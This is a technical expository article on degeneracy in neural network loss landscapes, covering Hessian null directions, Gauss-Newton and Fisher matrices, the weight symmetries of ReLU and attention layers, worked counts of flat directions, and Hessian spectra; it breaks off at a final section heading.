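# Degeneracy, projection and null directions in neural network loss landscapes

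## What it means for a direction in weight space to be flat

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the outputs fit a set of examples. Near the weights that training finds, there are usually many other settings that give the same or almost the same outputs. This is called degeneracy. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet defines it as the failure of the map from weights to functions to be one-to-one. Degeneracy matters to people who try to work out a network's mechanism from its weights. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that many weights play no part in the computation and obscure the ones that do. Degeneracy also affects which weights can be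 removed to make a network smaller, and perhaps how well a network handles new data.

Most work on degeneracy starts from the curvature of the loss, and borrows its vocabulary from calculus and linear algebra.

### Weights, loss and curvature

A network's N weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of one point in an N-dimensional space called weight space. N can be very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Plotting the loss as a height above each point of weight space gives a landscape, and training moves the weights downhill in it.

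The gradient is the list of N slopes, one per weight. It points uphill, and at a minimum it is zero. The Hessian, H, is the N-by-N matrix of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. For a vector v of length one, the curvature along v is vᵀHv. A step of length t from a minimum in the direction v raises the loss by ½t²·vᵀHv, plus terms in t³ and higher powers.

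An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only stretches, so Hv = λv, where the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. Because a Hessian is symmetric, it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A direction with a large eigenvalue is sharp, meaning that a small step along it raises the loss quickly. A direction with a zero eigenvalue is called null, or flat, and the null directions together make up the null space. The rank of H is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to N. In the interview, Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten variables that is a sum of only eight squares. Its Hessian has rank eight, and the other two variables can change without affecting the loss.

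The loss may still change along a direction of zero curvature because of higher-order terms. A direction is "exactly flat" only if the function or the loss does not change along it at any order. In practice, most small eigenvalues are not exactly zero, and a direction is near-null if its curvature is below a stated cut-off.

Orthogonal projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the part perpendicular to it. If mutually perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ span the subspace, the projection matrix is v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.

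### The smallest example

Take a network with one input, one output and two weights, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, and fit it to y = x. One training example, x = 1 and y = 1, is enough. The loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

and it is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The minima therefore form a curve, a hyperbola, and every point on it defines the same function. The Hessian has rows (w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 1) and (2w₁w₂ − 1, w₁²). At the point (1, 1) both rows are (1, 1), and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The sharp direction is (1, 1), in which both weights grow and the output grows with them. The flat direction is (1, −1), in which one weight grows while the other shrinks. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) contains the same calculation; a reader who checks it should know that its closing formula for the nonzero eigenvalue is too large by a factor of two, although the matrix above it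 is right.

A straight step along the flat direction leads to (1 + t, 1 − t), where the product of the weights is 1 − t² and the loss is ½t⁴. The loss rises because the zero-loss curve bends away from the straight step.

| t | Weights after a flat step | Product | Loss | Loss after an equal step along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.78 |
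| 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

At t = 0.1, the flat step raises the loss about 440 times less than the sharp one. At t = 1, the flat step makes the network output zero for every input. A path starting at (1, 1) must keep changing direction to stay on the curve. At (2, ½) the flat direction is (4, −1), and the direction computed at (1, 1) is no longer flat.

The sharp eigenvalue also changes along the curve. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) shows that for any loss that depends on two weights only through their product, the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is proportional to w₁² + w₂². Here the eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½), and it grows without limit further along the curve. The function is the same at all these points, so the size of an eigenvalue depends partly on how the weights encode the function.

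In the same example, projecting the update (0.3, 0.1) at (1, 1) onto the null space gives (0.1, −0.1) and leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0.2). The loss is 0.092 after the full step and 0.00005 after the projected step.

Larger networks contain many instances of the same structure. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that in a ReLU network, where each unit passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. For networks with no nonlinearity, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that under squared loss the minima form a smooth surface, and that the Hessian at those minima has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as the surface has dimensions.

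### The two parts of the Hessian

The Hessian mixes two effects, and much of the later work depends on keeping them apart. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row for each output on each example. Let rₖ be the residuals, output minus target. Differentiating the squared loss ½Σrₖ² twice gives

H = JᵀJ + Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It depends only on the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The second term multiplies the curvature of each output by that output's residual, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. For other losses, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs goes between Jᵀ and J, and the first derivative of the loss with respect to each output replaces rₖ.

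The second term vanishes when the network fits every example perfectly, because every residual is then zero. It also vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights. When a classifier is trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and labels of zero or one, each residual is a predicted probability minus its label, so it can become small but never exactly zero.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, add that the second term of the Hessian is small near points of zero gradient. This rule of thumb has exceptions. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at the origin, which *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (2021) identifies as the only saddle point of this loss. The Gauss-Newton matrix is also zero there, so the second term is the whole Hessian, with eigenvalues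 1 and −1.

The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian can differ in which directions count as flat. At (1, ½), the two-weight network computes x/2, as it does everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = ½. The Gauss-Newton matrix at that point has a null direction, (1, −½), which runs along the curve. The Hessian there has eigenvalues ¼ and 1, so it has no null direction. Kühn and Rosenow state the general rule that if a continuous change of the weights preserves the function, its direction is null for the Gauss-Newton matrix at any weights, but is guaranteed to be null for the Hessian only where the gradient is zero.

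For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the same as the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to its weights. To compute the Fisher matrix, one draws labels from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient of each label's log-probability, multiplies that gradient by its transpose, and averages the results. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give the condition for the two matrices to coincide: the loss must be the negative log-probability of an exponential-family distribution whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. Squared error (a Gaussian of fixed variance) and softmax cross-entropy both qualify. The matrices coincide because the second derivative of such a loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label, so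 averaging over labels leaves it unchanged. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) also derives this.

Kunstner and colleagues wrote their paper to warn about the similarly named "empirical Fisher", which uses the training labels in place of labels drawn from the model and does not in general measure curvature. In the two-weight network, the model fits its one example at (1, 1), so the gradient on that example is zero and the empirical Fisher is the zero matrix. Both directions therefore look flat, although one has curvature 2.

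### Same function, same outputs, same loss

A direction in weight space can be called flat in at least three senses. Moving the weights along it may leave the network's outputs unchanged on every possible input, leave them unchanged on a particular dataset but change them on other inputs, or leave only the average loss on that dataset unchanged while individual outputs change.

A linear model with three weights, f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃, shows how these senses differ. Suppose the dataset consists of the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each with target 0. Changing c doesn't affect the outputs on this dataset, but it changes the output on (0, 0, 1). Moving (a, b) along the unit circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) keeps the average squared loss constant but swaps the two errors. No change of weights preserves the function on every input. If the loss is exactly zero, preserving the loss is equivalent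 to preserving the outputs on the dataset, because zero loss fixes each of those outputs.

For ReLU networks, the difference between flatness on a dataset and flatness on all inputs can be made precise. In *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) use the rank of the Jacobian on a finite batch of inputs to count the independent directions in weight space that change the outputs on that batch. They prove, for networks with a single output, that near almost every weight setting the remaining dimensions form a surface on which the outputs on the batch stay exactly constant. The functional dimension is the largest rank that any finite batch can reach. Adding similar data may not raise the rank even when it is below this maximum. A ReLU network is linear, up to a constant, within each of many regions of input space, and *Functional dimension of feedforward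 ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that for most weights, one more well-placed point than the number of input coordinates is enough to yield all the constraints a region can supply.

The gap between outputs and loss is large in practice. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of an image classifier with 22 million parameters to change its internal activations as much as possible while holding one of three quantities fixed on 512 images. They compared the three at equal amounts of activation change. The figures below are for the largest change they tabulate.

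| Quantity held fixed | Numbers held fixed | Images that kept their predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 class scores for each image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

A fifth of the predictions changed although the average loss did not, so anyone who claims that a direction is flat needs to say which quantity stays constant and on which data.

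### Matching a network to its own outputs

The function-matching loss makes the second sense, same outputs on a dataset, into something one can differentiate. Fix the original weights θ₀ and a set of inputs, and for any other weights θ define

M(θ) = ½ · average over inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

The targets are the network's own original outputs, so the loss needs no labels. Bushnaq and colleagues omit the ½ and call their version the behavioural loss, while Kühn and Rosenow use the term self-target loss. Dropping the ½ doubles every eigenvalue, which matters when comparing cut-offs between papers.

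At θ₀ this loss has no negative curvature in any direction. Every residual is zero there by construction, so the second part of the Hessian vanishes, leaving JᵀJ averaged over the inputs. For any direction v, vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖², which is a squared length and cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when Jv = 0, that is, when a small step tv leaves every output on the dataset unchanged to first order in t. The outputs may still change in proportion to t², and the loss then grows as t⁴, as it did in the two-weight example. Away from θ₀, residuals can be nonzero, so the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues.

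The Hessian of the training loss can have negative eigenvalues, unlike that of the function-matching loss. Huang and colleagues compared the two on small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights, trained to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. At every trained network they examined, the training-loss Hessian had several hundred negative eigenvalues and the function-matching Hessian had none. A routine that looks for the smallest eigenvalues of the training-loss Hessian would therefore pick out downward-curving directions before flat ones.

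The training loss also had a leftover slope, because training stops when the gradient is small but not zero. This slope still changes the loss along a direction with zero curvature. In a worst-case test of 300 steps along flat directions of the training loss, that loss rose roughly tenfold, and nearly all of the increase came from the slope. When the same procedure used the function-matching loss, the training loss stayed within ten percent of its starting value.

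Requiring the outputs to match excludes networks that solve the task equally well with different outputs, so someone who wants the full range of solutions to a task has reason to work with the training loss and correct for its slope. Whether a direction is flat also depends on how M measures the difference between outputs. In a classifier, a weight change that adds the same amount to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. This change is flat if M uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but not if M uses the squared difference of the raw scores. With the KL divergence, the Hessian at θ₀ is the Fisher matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the KL divergence for language models.

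Using flat directions in a real network raises several practical questions. How many are there, and how many follow from the architecture alone rather than from the data or what the network learned? How can we find them when the full Hessian of a model the size of Kimi K3 would have about 8 × 10²⁴ entries? Can we move along them to change a network's internals, project them out to get a cleaner description, or delete the weights they involve? And what can we learn from their number about the network's mechanism or its performance on new data, given that the Hessian's rank can fail to reflect degeneracy that appears only beyond second order?

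## Counting the directions that are exactly flat

Some flat directions follow from the architecture alone, so we can count them before training starts. Others exist only because the training inputs never exercise part of the network, or because of what the network has learned. The architectural ones come from continuous symmetries, and we can derive a null direction from each symmetry in a few steps.

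### From a symmetry to a null direction

A continuous symmetry is a family of weight changes φ(α, θ) that varies smoothly with a number α, leaves the weights θ unchanged at α = 0, and keeps the network's function the same at every α. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x has a continuous symmetry that multiplies w₁ by e^α and divides w₂ by e^α. The generator g of a symmetry is the derivative of φ with respect to α at α = 0, which is the direction in which the weights start to move as α increases from 0. In this example, g = (w₁, −w₂). At (1, 1) this is (1, −1), and at (2, ½) it is (2, −½), a multiple of the flat direction (4, −1).

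The invariance condition is f(φ(α, θ), x) = f(θ, x). The right-hand side does not depend on α, so differentiating at α = 0 gives

J g = 0

where J is again the Jacobian. This holds at any weights and for any dataset, which is why g is null for the Gauss-Newton matrix everywhere. For the same reason the training loss L satisfies ∇L·g = 0. Differentiating that equation with respect to the weights gives

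H g + (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ∇L = 0

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this identity for every continuous symmetry of the loss. Where the gradient is zero, the identity reduces to Hg = 0. Elsewhere the gradient term can be nonzero, and the loss can then curve along g. For example, at (1, ½), with the target y = x, the gradient is (−¼, −½) and g is (1, −½). The gradient term is then (−¼, ½) and Hg is (¼, −½), which are both nonzero and sum to zero.

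The weights that compute the same function form a curve in this example and a curved surface in larger networks. Generators are tangent to that surface, so the number of independent generators is a lower bound on its dimension.

### What the architecture guarantees

ReLU layers can be rescaled one hidden neuron at a time, with the bias scaled along with the incoming weights. Each hidden neuron therefore gives one null direction, the generator of its rescaling, which consists of the incoming weights and bias followed by the outgoing weights with their signs reversed. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* uses this to show that the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and ten outputs has 25,720 weights and biases and 90 hidden neurons, so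 its functional dimension is at most 25,630.

Two linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them have far more freedom. For any invertible matrix B,

W₂W₁x = (W₂B⁻¹)(BW₁)x

Setting B = e^(αA) and differentiating gives the generator (AW₁, −W₂A). With h hidden units, A has h² free entries, and each normally gives a separate null direction. Kühn and Rosenow check this count for a network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs. The network has N² + NC weights, but its function depends only on the NC entries of the C-by-N product W₂W₁, so N² directions are null.

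The inserted matrix doesn't always account for every null direction. A linear network with 4 inputs, 3 hidden units and 2 outputs has 18 weights, and the product has 8 entries. That leaves 10 null directions, but a 3-by-3 matrix supplies only 9. The tenth exists because W₂ maps a three-dimensional hidden layer to two outputs, so it must send one hidden direction to zero. Changing W₁ so that its output changes only along that direction leaves the product the same. Such changes have four dimensions, one per input, and the inserted matrix already covers three of them. Kühn and Rosenow give the general formula for hidden widths between the input and output widths.

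A nonlinearity rules out most of these changes, because B must commute with it. For ReLU, this means that ReLU(Bp) = B·ReLU(p) for every vector p. Among matrices continuously connected to the identity, only diagonal matrices with positive entries satisfy this condition. Of the h² generators, only the h rescalings give exactly flat directions. The others give directions that are only approximately flat.

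Attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, contain pairs of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. A head's value matrix turns each position's vector into a shorter one with d entries, the head takes a weighted average of these across positions, and its output matrix maps the result back to full length. Because the average uses the same weights for every entry, multiplying the value matrix by any invertible d-by-d matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. This gives d² null directions per head, or 16,384 when d is 128.

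Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the same freedom for the query and key matrices, whose product determines the averaging weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the value-output symmetry does not depend on the positional encoding, but that rotary position embedding restricts the query-key symmetry. Rotary embedding rotates each query and key by position-dependent angles in d/2 separate planes, and a matrix inserted between queries and keys must commute with all of those rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) counts one free rotation angle per plane, or 64 for a head of width 128. One can also stretch each plane in the queries and shrink it by the same factor in the keys, which brings the total to 128 free parameters.

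In many transformers, several query heads share one value head. All the heads in a group must undergo the same change, so the count is proportional to the number of value heads. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 value heads of width 128 has 131,072 value-output null directions, a quarter of what 32 separate heads would have.

The last layer of a classifier adds a different kind of flat direction, because the softmax that turns its class scores, or logits, into probabilities gives the same result when all the scores shift by the same amount. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for one input to that layer, or to every class's bias, therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the digit classifier this makes 31 directions. If the outputs of interest are the probabilities, its ceiling drops from 25,630 to 25,599. The generators g of these directions are the same vectors at all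 weights, so ∂g/∂θ is zero and Hg = 0 holds even where the gradient is not zero.

| Component | Change that preserves the function | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer with h neurons | Scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down | h |
| Two linear layers joined by h units | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | h², sometimes more |
| Value and output matrices, head width d | The same | d² |
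| Query and key matrices, no rotary embedding | The same | d² |
| Query and key matrices, rotary embedding | Turn or stretch each plane | d |
| Softmax on a last layer with h inputs and biases | Add a constant across classes | h + 1 |
| Low-rank adapter of rank r (a fine-tuning add-on made of two thin matrices) | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | r² |
| Neuron followed by batch normalisation | Scale its incoming weights and bias | 1 |
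| Any layer of interchangeable neurons | Permute the neurons | 0 |

Permuting neurons adds no null directions because a permutation has no continuous parameter like α to differentiate with respect to. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their weights preserves the function but moves the weights to a separate point. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x. Its incoming weights are (1, −1) and so are its outgoing weights, and the swap turns both pairs into (−1, 1). Halfway between the two settings, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero instead of x. A layer of h neurons has h! such arrangements, each with the same number of null directions.

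For some architectures, mathematicians have proved that the known symmetries are the only ones. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, if two tanh networks meet certain conditions and compute the same function, they differ only by permutations and sign flips. Both changes are discrete, so such a network has no architectural null directions.

In ReLU networks, rescaling gives only a lower limit on the number of null directions. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives the example of a network with one input, two hidden neurons, a ReLU on the output and 7 weights and biases. Rescaling accounts for 2 null directions. At some weights these are the only ones, because the function has two bends, two slopes and an offset, which makes 5 free numbers. At other weights the output ReLU completely removes the effect of one hidden neuron. A single bend and a single slope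 then determine the function, so 5 directions are null.

### What the data and the learned weights add

Bushnaq and colleagues describe three further sources of freedom, which they offer as a starting point and not as a full account. All three follow from one formula. Consider a layer of weights W that receives activations aⱼ from the layer below and computes a preactivation pᵢ = ΣⱼWᵢⱼaⱼ for each neuron in the next layer. A bias fits this form as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects an output yₖ only through pᵢ, and the derivative of pᵢ with respect to Wᵢⱼ is aⱼ. By the chain rule,

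∂yₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂yₖ/∂pᵢ)·aⱼ

Bushnaq and colleagues call the first factor a Jacobian, but we call it the layer Jacobian to distinguish it from J. Changing W by a small matrix D changes output k by Σᵢⱼ(∂yₖ/∂pᵢ)Dᵢⱼaⱼ to first order. D is null if this sum is zero for every output on every example.

The sum can vanish because the activations are linearly dependent. Suppose a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on every example. Raising a neuron's weights on a₁ and a₂ by t and lowering its weight on a₃ by t leaves its preactivation unchanged. In general, if Σⱼcⱼaⱼ = 0 on every example, adding any multiple of c to any row of W leaves the preactivations unchanged. Each linear dependence among a layer's activations therefore gives one direction for each neuron in the next layer along which the loss on the dataset is exactly flat, for steps of any size.

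The dependences can be found by averaging aaᵀ over the dataset and looking for eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Bushnaq and colleagues note that in real networks the smallest eigenvalues are never exactly zero. If the activations have root-mean-square size s along some direction, changing the weights along that direction by δ changes the preactivations by about δs. When s is small, the corresponding weight directions are near-null, and the number counted depends on the cut-off.

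The sum can also vanish because of the layer Jacobians. If Σᵢrᵢ(∂yₖ/∂pᵢ) = 0 for every output and every example, moving the preactivations along r does not change the outputs to first order. One can then add any multiple of r to any column of W, which gives one free direction for each activation feeding the layer. In the linear network with 4 inputs, 3 hidden units and 2 outputs, the hidden direction that W₂ sends to zero is such an r.

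Moving along these directions changes the preactivations, and the output is guaranteed to stay constant only to first order. In a ReLU network, the output is a linear function of any one layer's preactivations until some neuron switches on or off, so small changes along these directions in one layer alone leave the output unchanged. Changing two layers together can still change it.

The two-weight network shows this at the origin, where it outputs zero. Changing either weight alone keeps the output at zero, but changing both by t gives the output t²x. Both directions are null, yet the weights that compute the zero function form two crossing lines and don't fill the plane. At (1, 0) the network also computes zero, but only one direction is null. The number of null directions can therefore differ between two weight settings that compute the same function.

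Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons in a layer synchronised if they are on for exactly the same examples in the dataset. Such a pair creates exactly flat directions that involve both its incoming and outgoing weights. When the neurons are on, both pass their preactivations through unchanged, and when they are off, both output zero. The pair therefore acts as a linear layer of width two on the examples where it is on. Multiplying its incoming weights by an invertible 2-by-2 matrix and its outgoing weights by the inverse leaves the network's outputs on the dataset unchanged, as long as both neurons stay on for the same examples as before.

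That matrix gives four directions. Two are rescalings, which the architecture already guarantees, and two are new. One new direction adds t times neuron 1's incoming weights to neuron 2's and subtracts t times neuron 2's outgoing weights from neuron 1's. For positive t, neuron 2's preactivation becomes p₂ + tp₁, which is positive exactly when both neurons were already on, so the outputs stay the same however large t is. For negative t, the outputs stay the same until neuron 2 turns on or off for some example. A block of s synchronised neurons has s² such directions, including s rescalings.

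The same happens when two attention heads in a layer have identical attention patterns on the whole dataset. Together they act as one head of width 2d, and a 2d-by-2d matrix can go between their combined value and output matrices, which gives 4d² directions. The separate heads already account for 2d² of them, so 2d² are new, provided the value matrices have full rank.

### A worked count

Take a ReLU network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden neurons, 2 outputs and no biases. It has 16 + 8 = 24 weights, and its outputs are raw scores. Suppose x₄ = x₁ + x₂ on every training input, and hidden neurons 1 and 2 are active on exactly the same training inputs.

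| Source | Directions freed | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | | 24 |
| Rescaling, one for each hidden neuron | 4 | 20 |
| x₄ = x₁ + x₂, one for each hidden neuron | 4 | 16 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 fire together | 2 | 14 |

We can check the result by counting the function's own degrees of freedom. The training inputs span only three dimensions, because x₁, x₂ and x₃ determine x₄. When neuron 3 is on, it adds to the output a 2-by-3 matrix times the input. This matrix is a column of two outgoing weights times a row of three effective incoming weights. It has 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, since scaling the column up and the row down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. Neuron 4 also contributes 4. Neurons 1 and 2 are on for the same training inputs, so the outputs on those inputs depend only on the sum of their two matrices. That sum can be any 2-by-3 matrix, so it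 has 6 degrees of freedom, and the total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14.

The check assumes that the data determine each of the three matrices separately. This holds if the data include three linearly independent inputs on which only the pair fires, three on which only neuron 3 fires, and three on which only neuron 4 fires. With fewer examples, more directions become null. Five examples with two outputs each give J only ten rows, so at least 14 of the 24 directions are null whatever the weights are.

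### Counting the same direction twice

The three sources in the worked example do not overlap, so their counts add up, but in other cases sources can overlap. Suppose that neuron 4 never fires on the training data. All six of its weights, four incoming and two outgoing, are then free. The earlier total of 10 null directions already includes two of these six: neuron 4's rescaling, and the change to its incoming weights that is possible because x₄ = x₁ + x₂. The new total is therefore 10 + 6 − 2 = 14. This increase of four matches the four degrees of freedom that the function loses with neuron 4, which leave it with ten.

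An overlap is harder to spot when neurons 1 and 2 have proportional incoming weights. One neuron's activation is then a fixed multiple of the other's, and by the rule above this linear dependence frees two directions, one per output. Both are already among the four directions from the 2-by-2 matrix, so the total stays at 10 rather than rising to 12. The pair keeps its 6 degrees of freedom as long as the two neurons' outgoing weights point in different directions, because small changes to the incoming weights can then produce any small change in the pair's 2-by-3 matrix.

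Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this kind of double-counting and offer a correction. After counting the dependent activations, they add r² directions for each synchronised block, where r is the rank of the block's preactivations on the data. In the example with proportional weights, r is 1 for the pair, so the total comes to 9, one too few. The algebra of matrix products gives r·q directions per block instead, where q is the rank of the block's outgoing weights. In this example r·q is 2, which gives the correct total of 10. The published rule is right when r and q are equal, as in the original worked example.

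The flat directions produced by dependences on the two sides of one weight matrix also overlap. If there are m dependences among the activations and k among the layer Jacobians, mk directions belong to both groups.

Computing the rank of J, when feasible, avoids all this bookkeeping. The number of null directions of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the number of weights minus that rank, even when the sources of those directions overlap. When there are few examples, the matrix JJᵀ is smaller than J and has the same rank. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses this equality to connect the count to the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for studying how networks train.

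The rank also usually gives the number of directions that stay flat at higher orders. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) prove that near almost every setting of the weights, all the null directions of J are tangent to a surface on which the outputs on the dataset stay constant. This extends Grigsby and Lindsey's result for one output to any number of outputs. The exceptions, such as the origin of the two-weight network, occupy zero volume in weight space. They also prove that rescaling or permuting neurons leaves the rank unchanged, whereas rescaling can change the sizes of the Hessian's eigenvalues, as the two-weight network showed.

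Counting the flat directions by source is still useful, because the rank gives only their total number. We need to know a direction's source to explain why it is flat or to predict whether it will stay flat on new inputs.

### Flat on the data but not on other inputs

Architectural directions are flat on every possible input, but directions that are flat because of the training data may not be flat on other inputs. Suppose again that x₄ = x₁ + x₂ on all training inputs, and that one neuron has incoming weights (1, 1, 0, 0). Its preactivation on the training data is x₁ + x₂. The weights (1 + t, 1 + t, 0, −t) give the same preactivation there for every t, and t = −1 gives the weights (0, 0, 0, 1). On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), where x₄ ≠ x₁ + x₂, the preactivation is 2 with the original weights and 0 with the weights (0, 0, 0, 1).

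Training on the data cannot determine which of them results. Under plain gradient descent, every update to the neuron's incoming weights is a combination of training inputs, which are all perpendicular to c = (1, 1, 0, −1). The component of the weights along c therefore keeps its random initial value.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, removes this arbitrariness. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it pushes the unused component towards zero, because shrinking that component does not change the loss. In the example, it leads to the weights (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅔), the shortest vector in the family. The preactivation on the input (1, 1, 0, 0) is then ⅔, the same value that every member of the family gives for the nearest input that fits the pattern, (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅔). The part of the input that departs from the training data no longer affects the preactivation.

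Whether that response is desirable depends on what the departure means. The response also takes time to develop. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.001, the unused component shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step, so more than a third of it remains after 10,000 steps. In hidden layers, the activations change during training, so the set of unused directions changes too.

Weight decay gives no comparable protection for a pair of synchronised neurons. If an input activates only one of them, it breaks their symmetry, and weight settings that gave the same outputs on all the training data can give different outputs on that input.

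To measure how much the choice of inputs matters, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained digit classifiers on 6,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They computed the rank of J on the training images, on 20,000 test images, and on random inputs. At the end of training, the rank on random inputs was usually at or very near the maximum that rescaling allows. Where it reaches that maximum, the only small weight changes that preserve the outputs on those inputs are rescalings. The rank was lower on real digits, so the network had directions that were flat for digits but changed its outputs on random inputs.

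In one run with the 25,720-parameter classifier, the rank on random inputs started at its maximum possible value of 25,630 and fell to 24,769 after 3,000 passes through the training data. By then 951 directions were null even on 20,000 random inputs, and rescaling explains only 90 of them. The rank on the training images also fell throughout the run, and that on the test images fell more slowly.

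In networks with up to about 21,000 parameters, J had nearly the same rank on training and test images, so the test images exposed almost no new directions. In larger networks the rank was higher on the test images, so some weight changes with no first-order effect on the training images did alter the outputs on other digits. Part of this gap in the largest networks reflects the number of examples. With 6,000 images and ten outputs, J has 60,000 rows, fewer than the largest network's 82,205 parameters. At 25,720 parameters, the number of rows does not limit the rank.

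The rank also depends on how varied the inputs are. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added random noise to the images and trained the 25,720-parameter network from scratch at each noise level. The rank on the training images rose with the noise and came close to the ceiling at the highest levels.

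## Why most other directions are nearly flat

Exact symmetries explain only a small part of the flatness in a trained ReLU network. Kühn and Rosenow trained an image classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, no biases and 410,880 weights. The network has 384 exactly flat directions, 256 from rescalings and 128 from softmax shifts. Only about 900 directions were distinctly sharp, and more than 409,000 others had little curvature.

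### The shape of the spectrum

The spectrum of a Hessian is its set of eigenvalues. In trained networks, most eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, and a few, called outliers, are much larger. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) traces this pattern to work by Sagun and colleagues in 2016 and 2018 on networks small enough for exact computation. They found that the number of outliers closely matches the number of classes. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues reported similar spectra across a wide range of architectures and datasets.

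The pattern appears even in tiny networks. Arjevani repeats one of the early experiments, in which a network separates two round Gaussian clouds of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two outputs, giving 18 weights and biases. At the minima that training reaches, 12 of the 18 eigenvalues are zero. Rescaling and the softmax shift account for only 7 of these zeros.

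### Fewer examples than weights

The simplest explanation of the bulk is a shortage of data. The Gauss-Newton matrix must have null directions whenever the network has more weights than J has rows, as in the earlier case of five examples and 24 weights. Sagun and colleagues used this argument in 2018 to explain part of the bulk.

The argument is correct, but it does not guarantee any flat directions once data are plentiful. Kühn and Rosenow trained their classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Because softmax ignores a common shift of the scores, each image constrains nine independent outputs, for a total of 450,000 constraints. This is more than the number of weights in the network, yet the bulk remains. Arjevani points out that the bulk also persists when the loss is an average over the whole input distribution, where no finite number of examples limits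 the rank. The argument also covers only the Gauss-Newton matrix, but large null spaces occur even at weights where the second part of the Hessian is not small.

Another approach treats the Hessian as a partly random matrix. Such models reproduce the broad shape of the spectrum, but they generally describe very large networks, so they do not explain why 12 of 18 eigenvalues are zero in a tiny network.

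Arjevani describes another problem that more data does not fix, which is that a Hessian computed by automatic differentiation can miss real curvature in the expected loss of a ReLU network. For example, the average of ReLU(x − w) over standard normal inputs x has a second derivative with respect to w of about 0.40 at w = 0. But for any single x, the function is straight on both sides of its kink, so automatic differentiation returns zero, and averaging over more examples still gives zero. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem because it uses only first derivatives.

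### Turning a linear network into a ReLU network

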